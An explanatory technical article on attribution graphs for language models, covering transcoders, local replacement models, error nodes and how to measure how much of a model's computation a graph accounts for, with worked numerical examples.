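# What attribution graphs show about the original network: replacement models, error nodes and untested inputs

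## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, the candidate outputs and a set of intermediate units, and each edge has a number for how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced the graphs in their present form in *Circuit Tracing*, extending a method that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had developed on small open models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models.

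To build an attribution graph, researchers first construct a substitute network whose parts are easier to interpret than the original's, and then trace the computation through it. The graph therefore describes the substitute rather than the network that produced the output.

### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the *logits*, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, which starts out as the token's *embedding* (a vector that the model stores for each entry of its vocabulary). Every layer then adds something to this vector. The running total is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Dunefsky and colleagues, with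 $x_{pre}^{(l,t)}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$ at position $t$, one layer does this:

$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{pre}^{(l,t)};\, x_{pre}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The first line is attention, in which each head $h$ copies information to position $t$ from that position and the ones before it. The second line is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix to return to a vector of the original size. Each unit that applies the nonlinear function is a neuron.

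Each part of the network only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts. This lets us ask how much of a later quantity came from each earlier part, but nonlinear operations in three places make this hard to calculate. The first is the *attention pattern*, the weights with which an attention head draws on each position. The head computes these weights nonlinearly (its "QK circuit"), but given the weights, what it copies is a linear function of the stream (its "OV circuit"). The second is normalization, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. The third is the MLP neurons. Holding the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values on a given prompt makes attention and normalization linear, so only the MLPs remain to be dealt with.

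### Neurons, superposition and features

Neurons are the obvious units for describing an MLP, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated things. Interpretability researchers mostly attribute this to *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

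The usual remedy is to train a second, much wider set of units, called *features*, on the model's activations, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given input. To label a feature, a researcher collects the passages of text on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a token the model is preparing to produce. But a feature is defined only as a learned unit that is active on few inputs, so it may not correspond to anything a person would name.

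For a while the standard tool was the sparse autoencoder, which uses features to reconstruct the activations at one place in the network. It breaks down the model's state at that place but doesn't show how the model gets from one state to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that reads from the residual stream after an MLP. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames, located before the MLP, caused the later feature to activate. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would have done the same, or whether there are prompts on which the Polish feature is active and the later one is not. The many neurons between the two features each apply a nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection varies with the input, and a result on one prompt is weak evidence about others.

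### Transcoders, per-layer and cross-layer

A *transcoder* gets round this by standing in for the MLP itself. It receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, using sparse features in the middle. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, for an MLP input $x$:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines how active it is on a given input, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

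$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1,$$

where the first term rewards accurate prediction and the second charges for total activity. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

To compare how readable the features are, Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on layer 15 of the small open model Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features and judged each without knowing its source. They rated 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and one uninterpretable, against 38 and four for the autoencoder, and marked the remaining eight in each group "maybe". The sample was small and came from one layer, and the judges had invented the method, but the result suggests that transcoder features are no harder to interpret than autoencoder features.

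A transcoder of this kind is a *per-layer transcoder* (PLT), since its features write only to the output of the layer they read from. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) instead. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the original model's residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP there, and $L$ the number of layers, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

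$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU returns zero for any number below a learned threshold and leaves numbers above it unchanged. The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ use when they write to layer $\ell$, so every feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it reaches. The training loss is the sum of

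$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

with $N$ features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ for all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors strung together, and $\lambda$ and $c$ as constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1. A very active feature therefore costs hardly more than a fairly active one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by the decoder's length closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink every activation and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate.

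The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token position. The largest for 18L, an 18-layer research model on which Ameisen and colleagues did much of their testing, has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each position.

Features are allowed to write across layers because transformers often amplify the same information repeatedly. In many transformers the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so information fades relative to the rest unless later layers keep amplifying it. PLTs represent each round of amplification with a new feature. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from PLTs contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while with a CLT these all collapse into features at layer 1. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7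 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, compared many variants on GPT-2, an old open model. They found that CLTs generally captured more of the computation than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute because each feature needs so many decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre GPU) to train a two-million-feature CLT for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours to train a five-million-feature one for the 9-billion version. A university group could manage smaller runs. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report using their open-source library, *CLT-Forge*, to train a CLT with 65,536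 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

With a trained transcoder in hand, there are three networks to keep apart.

The *original model* is the model whose behaviour researchers want to explain, such as Haiku. Anthropic's papers call it the "underlying model". It accepts any text as input.

The *replacement model* is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's prediction. Attention and normalization operate as usual. Like the original, it accepts any text, so one can compare the two models' answers. However, errors can compound from layer to layer, because the transcoder learned from the original model's activations but here receives activations that earlier transcoder predictions have already distorted.

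A *local replacement model* is built for a single prompt. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalization divisors, and the *reconstruction error* at each layer and position, which is the original MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. They then fix these values as constants inside the replacement model. On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original, because the recorded errors make up for whatever the transcoder missed. It doesn't apply to other prompts, because their constants would be different. Researchers can also perturb it on its own prompt, for example by changing a feature's value and computing the effects while the constants stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to the Taylor approximation of a function, which agrees with the function at one point and drifts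 away from it with distance.

Attribution graphs describe the local replacement model.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- An *embedding node* for each token of the prompt.
- A *feature node* for each feature that is active at a given position. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes.
- An *error node* for each layer and position, which carries the reconstruction error there. It has outgoing edges and no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it.
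- An *output node* for each of the most probable next tokens.

Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. The weight of an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is its direct contribution to $t$ on this prompt. In the simplest case, two PLT features at the same position with no attention between them, Dunefsky and colleagues get the contribution by multiplying the source's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt and the dot product does not. In general, Ameisen and colleagues define

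$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are its layer and position, and $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are those of the target. The number $w_{s \to t}$ is a *virtual weight*, meaning that the source affects the target as if a connection of that strength ran between them, although no single parameter of the network stores it. The sum covers every layer that the source writes to before the target reads. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream at one place on the stream at another. Ameisen and colleagues compute it in the original model while treating attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs as constants.

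Under those conditions, $J$ is a sum over all the routes that information can take from source to target. At each step, a route either stays at its position, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's copying matrix and the recorded attention weight. No route passes through an MLP, because the features and error nodes replace the MLPs. Every edge is therefore a direct effect. When one feature influences another through a third, the graph represents that influence as a path of two edges.

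Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so the weight of an edge from one of them is the node's vector, passed through $J$, dotted with the target's encoder vector.

This construction has a convenient consequence. The *pre-activation* of a feature, the number that goes into JumpReLU, is the sum of the feature's incoming edges. To see why, start from the definition of the pre-activation as the product of the residual stream with the encoder vector, $h_t = (x_{c_t}^{\ell_t})^{T} W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$. The stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that attention and the MLPs have added. Each MLP output equals the transcoder's prediction plus the reconstruction error, exactly, since the error is by definition the difference. The prediction is in turn a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by a feature's activation. And attention, with its pattern and divisors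 held constant, is linear, so what it delivers is a sum of separate deliveries from each earlier source. Everything in the stream thus traces back to some embedding, active feature or error node. Writing $v_s^{\ell}$ for the vector that node $s$ adds at layer $\ell$ (for a feature, $a_s W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$),

$$h_t = \sum_{s} \sum_{\ell} (v_s^{\ell})^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t} W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

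If the transcoder has bias terms, as in the formulas of Dunefsky and colleagues, they add a constant to the pre-activation. Without them, a feature with incoming edges of +6, +3 and −2 has a pre-activation of 7. If its threshold is 4, the pre-activation exceeds it, so the feature's activation is also 7, and the three edges account for all of it. Output nodes work the same way, except that they use the vector that converts the residual stream into a given token's logit instead of the encoder vector.

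A program computes all the edges into a target node with one backward pass through the original model. The total computation grows linearly with the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph heavily before examining it.

### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organisation. 18L completed it with "DAG", a single token. The attribution graph for that token has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

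Three features are active at the word "Digital", each responding to it in different letter cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and the three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues draw them as one box. The model makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads carry the information there, and it activates features that the researchers label "say D_", where the underscore stands for any letter. The edge from a "Digital" feature to a "say D_" feature is the "Digital" feature's activation times a virtual weight, which consists of routes through attention heads from one position to the other. "Analytics" likewise promotes "say _A". Features in layer 13 and beyond are labelled "say DA_" and "say DAG", and the "say DAG" features raise the logit of the "DAG" token. Each group of features also has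 a direct edge to the output, which represents the information that attention delivers without passing through another MLP feature.

Some other features respond to being inside an acronym, and others to an N at the start of one. Both kinds have positive edges to the "DAG" logit, which makes sense because the model has to continue an acronym that already starts with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns, which the graph cannot show because it takes those patterns as given.

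### Tools and open models

Only Anthropic has the access needed to make graphs of Haiku, but anyone can now make them for a range of open models. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) takes a prompt, computes and prunes the graph, and opens it in an interactive viewer. It also lets the user change feature values and rerun the model. By default it traces back from the ten most probable next tokens, or from fewer if they make up 95% of the probability. According to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can generate graphs without writing code. Despite its name, the library's `ReplacementModel` object bundles the original model with its transcoders. The graphs it produces are still graphs of the local replacement model.

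At publication in November 2025, the *circuit-tracer* library had transcoders for Gemma-2 (2B), 1-billion-parameter Llama models and the Qwen-3 family up to 14 billion parameters. As of May 2026, its PyPI page also lists a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B) and PLTs for Gemma-3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The PyPI package comes from a fork of the original code. Neuronpedia also announced in 2026 that the library supports Top-K transcoders from a team at Meta, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features active. Most of the available transcoders are PLTs, so a typical graph of an open model will have longer paths and more repeated features than the published graphs of Haiku.

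In the finished graph, every active feature's value is exactly the sum of its incoming edges plus, in some cases, a constant, no matter how good the transcoder is. This exactness applies only to the local replacement model, which is built for one prompt and includes whatever the transcoder failed to predict as unexplained constants. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs of Haiku as hypotheses about Haiku, which they go on to test.

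## Error nodes and why a graph always matches the model on its own prompt

With $y^{\ell}$ for the original MLP's output and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the transcoder's prediction, the reconstruction error that an error node carries is

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}.$$

The local replacement model holds this vector constant, which is why it agrees with the original on its own prompt.

### Why the match is automatic

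A short argument shows that the agreement could not fail. Both models start from the same token embeddings. Suppose their residual streams still agree on entering some layer. Attention uses the weights that researchers recorded from the original, so it adds the same vectors in both models, and the inputs to the two MLPs agree as well. The transcoder's features then take the same values as when researchers recorded the errors, and its prediction is again $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. (With a CLT, the prediction also draws on features in earlier layers, which agree for the same reason.) Adding the stored error gives

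$$\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + (y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}) = y^{\ell},$$

which is the original MLP's output. So the streams agree on leaving the layer too, and the argument repeats all the way up to the logits.

The match doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder. If a transcoder output zero for every input, each error would equal the whole MLP output and the graph would contain no features, but the logits would still match exactly. A transcoder with random weights would also give an exact match, and its graph would look more informative because it would contain active features with weighted edges between them.

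So the match is no evidence that the explanation is right, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee the two models use the same mechanisms. Evidence has to come from a test the transcoder could have failed, such as running the replacement model, which has no stored errors and can give the wrong answer. Tests of individual features need care too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

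### A model that computes an absolute value

Suppose the original model takes one number $x$ and returns $|x|$. Its MLP does this with two neurons, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. If the transcoder is trained only on positive numbers, it could learn a single feature, $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and have zero error on every training example.

The table below gives the original's output, the transcoder's prediction and the error for four inputs. The last two columns give the outputs of two local replacement models, one built at $x = -2$ and the other at $x = 2$, when they run on each input with their stored errors unchanged.

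| Input $x$ | Original | Transcoder | Error | Local model built at −2 | Local model built at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

At $x = 2$, the graph has one feature with an activation of 2, which contributes 2 to the output, and the error is 0. This explanation is correct for this input, because the original network's $\text{ReLU}(x)$ neuron was active and its other neuron was not.

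At $x = -2$ the feature is inactive and the error node supplies the whole answer. The graph has no path from the input to the output, because the only feature that could connect them is off and the error node has no incoming edges. Changing $x$ does change the original's answer, but a reader who took the graph at face value would conclude that it doesn't. At $x = -3$, for example, the original gives 3, while the local model built at $x = -2$ still gives 2.

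None of this is visible in the clean graph at $x = 2$. The local model built there returns 0 at $x = -3$, which is further off than the output of the model built at $x = -2$. A small error on one prompt shows that the transcoder predicted well on that prompt, but not whether it predicts well on inputs where the second neuron is active.

### Why an error stays with its prompt

Write $T(x)$ for the transcoder's prediction and $e(x)$ for the error at input $x$. The original's output at a new input $x'$ is $T(x') + e(x')$. The local replacement model built at $x$ returns $T(x') + e(x)$ instead. The gap between them is

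$$e(x') - e(x),$$

so the local model tracks the original for as long as the error stays the same. In the example, the gap between −2 and −3 is $3 - 2 = 1$.

This limits Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with a Taylor approximation. A first-order Taylor approximation matches both a function's value and its slope at the chosen point, but the local replacement model only has to match the value. At $x = -2$, the original has a slope of −1 and the local model has a slope of 0. If $x$ moves to −2.1, the original's output rises from 2 to 2.1 while the local model's stays at 2. The discrepancy is small, but the local model has missed the entire change. Where the transcoder captures the computation, as at $x = 2$, the slopes agree and the comparison holds up better.

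In a full network, a discrepancy at one layer changes what later layers receive. Features in those layers may take different values or switch on or off, and a JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to its threshold value when it switches on. So even a small change to the input can change the local model's output abruptly while the original model's output changes smoothly.

Researchers also can't reuse the errors from one prompt on another. Each error belongs to a layer and a token position, and position 7 of a new prompt will usually hold a different word in a different context. Even at matching positions, a reused error can be wrong. In the table, reusing the error from −2 at $x = 2$ doubles the correct answer. The right error for a new prompt is the original MLP's output on that prompt minus the transcoder's prediction, so finding it requires running the original on the new prompt. Researchers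 can build an exactly matching model for any prompt, but only after the original has produced its answer, so the match can't be used to predict that answer.

### What a missing feature does to the rest of the graph

In the original model, an error is the difference between two functions of the residual stream, so it depends on the prompt and on earlier layers. The graph omits that dependence. If an early feature affects the output through a computation that the transcoder missed, the graph attributes the effect to the error node, and the early feature looks less important than it was.

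One missing feature can therefore cut off a long explanation. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking", and it is one of their reasons for preferring CLTs, whose shorter paths have fewer places to break. If one of the per-layer transcoders behind the seven-step Copenhagen path had lacked its Copenhagen feature, the signal would have passed through an error node and the trace would have stopped there.

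In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) in one case could not tell whether a concept was missing from the model or only from the transcoders. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where choosing between "is" and "are" depends on the number that comes next. The graphs often contained a feature for that number when it was 1, less often when it was 2 or 3, and still less often when it was larger. The models may treat small numbers differently, or the transcoders may lack features for larger ones. If the transcoders lack them, whatever the MLPs wrote about those numbers would be in the error nodes.

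### Errors as nodes in sparse feature circuits

Error nodes predate attribution graphs in their present form. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They wrote each activation vector as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term, and treated both the features and the error terms as nodes in the model's computation. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

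In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, error nodes can receive edges, unlike in attribution graphs. Marks and colleagues estimate each edge by taking derivatives through the original network, which also works when the target is an error term. A reader can then see which earlier features influenced an error, though still not what the error represents. Attribution graphs leave out these edges to preserve linearity. An edge into an MLP's error would have to pass through the MLP's own neurons, which the transcoder is meant to avoid.

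They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". To find out how much of this ability a circuit $C$ explains, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. On average over four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

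The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated and interpreted did much worse. They set a high threshold for including nodes to keep the number manageable, and the resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. The gap between this score and the average may exist because the annotated circuit covers only one of the four sentence types. Their interpretation, that the model detects the subject's number and then carries it past the end of the relative clause, rests on a circuit that recovers about a fifth of the model's performance.

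They also removed the error nodes to see how much the circuits relied on them. Removing the residual-stream errors "severely disrupts the model" and lowered the best performance that any circuit could reach. Removing the errors at MLP and attention outputs did less harm. This is expected, because the residual stream carries everything that later layers read, while an MLP or attention output is a single addition to it. Attribution graphs have errors only at MLP outputs, so they avoid the most harmful kind, but they have these errors at every layer. Agreement in a 70-million-parameter model is also weak evidence about Haiku.

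But the errors alone were not enough, at least for this task. When Marks and colleagues removed just a few feature nodes and left every error in place, the model could no longer do the task.

### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues report an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest CLT of their 18-layer model, and 21.7% for the largest CLT of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's CLT has three times as many features. The error on a single prompt can be much higher. For example, one prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware, and almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

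The size of an error vector is a poor guide to its effect, so the 11.5% figure doesn't mean that the graph explains 88.5% of the model. The weight of an edge from an error node depends on how well the error lines up with the target's input direction. A small error in that direction can matter more than a large one at right angles to it. For example, Marks and colleagues trained an autoencoder for the MLP at layer 2 that explained 99% of the variance, and one for the MLP at layer 1 that explained 85%. Yet substituting the reconstruction for the original activations raised the model's prediction loss by 0.11 at layer 2 and only 0.06 at layer 1.

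### What the errors contain

In 2024 Gurnee reported evidence that the errors of sparse autoencoders don't act like random noise, which might have little effect on the model's output. Putting an autoencoder's reconstruction into a model raised the prediction loss more than a random change of the same size did, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

Later experiments made the result look less strange. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises two follow-up studies in which the effect went away when the change followed the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. A random change probably affects the model too little to be a fair comparison. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that random directions in their own experiments may fall where the model is relatively inactive. The errors look no worse than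 ordinary variation in the model's activations, but that variation carries information the model uses, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the errors as noise.

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's activity that sparse features fail to capture. Ameisen and colleagues attribute some of it to their dictionaries being too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. If that were the whole explanation, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. Engels and colleagues tested how predictable autoencoder errors are, using publicly released autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and checked the predictions on the rest.

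The size of the error was surprisingly predictable, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The error vector itself was harder to predict, and the share explained ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so switching to a larger autoencoder may not fix a large error at a particular word.

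Engels and colleagues then split each error into the part that a linear function can predict and the part that it can't. As the autoencoders grew by several orders of magnitude, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers at a given level of sparsity. They infer that the features a larger dictionary would add must be in the linear part, the only one that shrinks. The nonlinear part seems to consist of something else, because new autoencoders reconstructed it less well than the linear part and found less interpretable features in it. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to their size.

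The claim that this remainder would survive in much larger dictionaries is extrapolated from results on autoencoders. A transcoder has a harder job because it has to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives. A transcoder's errors can therefore include computations it never learned, like the second neuron in the absolute-value example, as well as concepts it has no feature for. Engels and colleagues found that choosing the feature activations more carefully barely reduced the nonlinear error, but adding a linear function of the outputs of autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more. This is encouraging for CLTs, whose features also pass information from earlier layers to later ones, so a CLT may recover some of what a single-layer dictionary misses. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed dark matter among the documented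 failures of methods that recover features from networks.

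## How much of the computation a graph accounts for

Four numbers measure how well a transcoder captures the original model, and they are easy to confuse. The table lists them separately, with the values Ameisen and colleagues report for the largest CLT of 18L, their research model.

| Measure | What researchers run | What they measure | Value for 18L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | The replacement model, without stored errors | How often its most probable next token is also the original's | 50% of selected prompts |
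| Reconstruction error | The transcoder, on the original model's activations | How far its predictions fall from the MLP outputs | About 11.5% |
| Replacement score | One attribution graph | Share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and not at error nodes | 0.61 on one prompt |
| Completeness score | One attribution graph | Share of the input to influential nodes that does not come from error nodes | 0.80 on the same prompt |

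### Agreement and reconstruction error

Top-1 agreement is the only one of the four that tests the replacement model as a working language model. It measures how often the replacement model and the original rank the same next token first. Ameisen and colleagues measured it on short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, leaving out its books. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only those that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The 10-million-feature CLT matched the original on half of the remaining tokens.

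This filter makes it hard to generalize the 50% figure to ordinary text. Very confident predictions, such as the end of a stock phrase, are probably easy for the replacement model too, so excluding them should lower the figure. Excluding the original model's mistakes probably raises it, since the original model's probability is often spread over several tokens when its top prediction is wrong. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

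Agreement also records only whether the two models rank the same token first. If the original model gives its top two candidates 31% and 30%, a tiny change can reverse them and count as a failure. A top candidate that falls from 75% to 20% in the replacement model still counts as a success if it stays first. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result. The test covers only one token, though. If the replacement model generated a whole paragraph, each wrong word would become part of the input for the next one.

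Reconstruction error is a less demanding test because the transcoder gets a correct input at every layer, so its errors can't compound. This is how the average error can be 11.5% while the replacement model gives a different answer from the original network on half the prompts.

The reconstruction error also depends on how strong the sparsity penalty was in training. For 18L, Ameisen and colleagues kept the penalty constant as they trained larger CLTs, and the error fell while the number of active features stayed about the same. For Haiku, they raised the penalty with size because otherwise the number of active features grew. Haiku's CLT was also trained on a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data, while 18L has no finetuning. So the gap between Haiku's 21.7% error and 18L's 11.5% reflects these training choices as well as the difference between the two models.

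### The influence matrix

Neither number measures how much of a particular graph depends on error nodes. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences every other node along all the paths between them.

The calculation starts from the table of edge weights, in which each row is a target and each column a source. Each weight is replaced with its absolute value, or negative weights are set to zero, and each row is then divided by its sum so that the inputs to any node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{t,s}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$.

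The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If F2 supplies half of the output's input and F1 supplies half of F2's, then the path from F1 through F2 has a strength of 0.25. Multiplying $A$ by itself adds up all the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The *indirect influence matrix* adds up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

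where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second form follows because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$. The sum always has a finite value here. Edges run only from earlier to later steps of the computation, so there is a longest path, and every power of $A$ beyond its length is zero.

A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$. When the graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token. On a sample of 20 prompts, they removed features from the original model one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The influence score predicted the size of the change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

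### Two scores from one matrix

Suppose we follow influence backwards from the output. It can end in only two kinds of place, token embeddings and error nodes, since every other node has incoming edges of its own. And because each node's inputs add up to 1, the influence that ends at tokens and the influence that ends at errors also add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' part. Writing $p_t$ for the probability of output node $t$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, and $q_s$ for the influence of node $s$,

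$$q_s = \sum_{t} p_t B_{t,s}, \qquad R = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{tokens}} q_s.$$

The total used to compute this score has to include paths that start at error nodes, which verbal definitions can leave out. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), for example, describes the score as the fraction of paths from embeddings to outputs that run entirely through features. Taken literally, that fraction would always be 100%, because error nodes have no incoming edges and so no path that starts at a token can pass through one.

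For the completeness score, take each node that has inputs and find the share that comes from errors, $\varepsilon_n$. Then average what is left, giving more weight to influential nodes:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{n} q_n (1 - \varepsilon_n)}{\sum_{n} q_n}, \qquad \varepsilon_n = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{errors}} A_{n,s}.$$

An output node has no influence on itself in $B$, so its weight would be zero. The calculation below instead weights it by its probability $p_t$, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune a graph.

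Here is a graph with one token, two features and one output. The numbers are the shares in $A$.

| Target | From the token | From F1 | From F2 | From errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9 | – | – | 0.1 |
| F2 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Output | – | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

F2 affects the output only directly, so its influence is 0.5. F1 has a direct influence of 0.3 and an indirect influence of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ through F2, for a total of 0.55. The token acts only through F1, so its influence is $0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$, which is the replacement score. The errors account for the remaining 0.505, of which 0.2 reaches the output directly, 0.25 enters at F2, and 0.055 enters at F1.

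For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from features. F1 has a weight of 0.55 and a non-error share of 0.9, and F2 has a weight of 0.5 and a non-error share of 0.5. The score is

$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.55 + 0.5} = \frac{1.545}{2.05} \approx 0.75.$$

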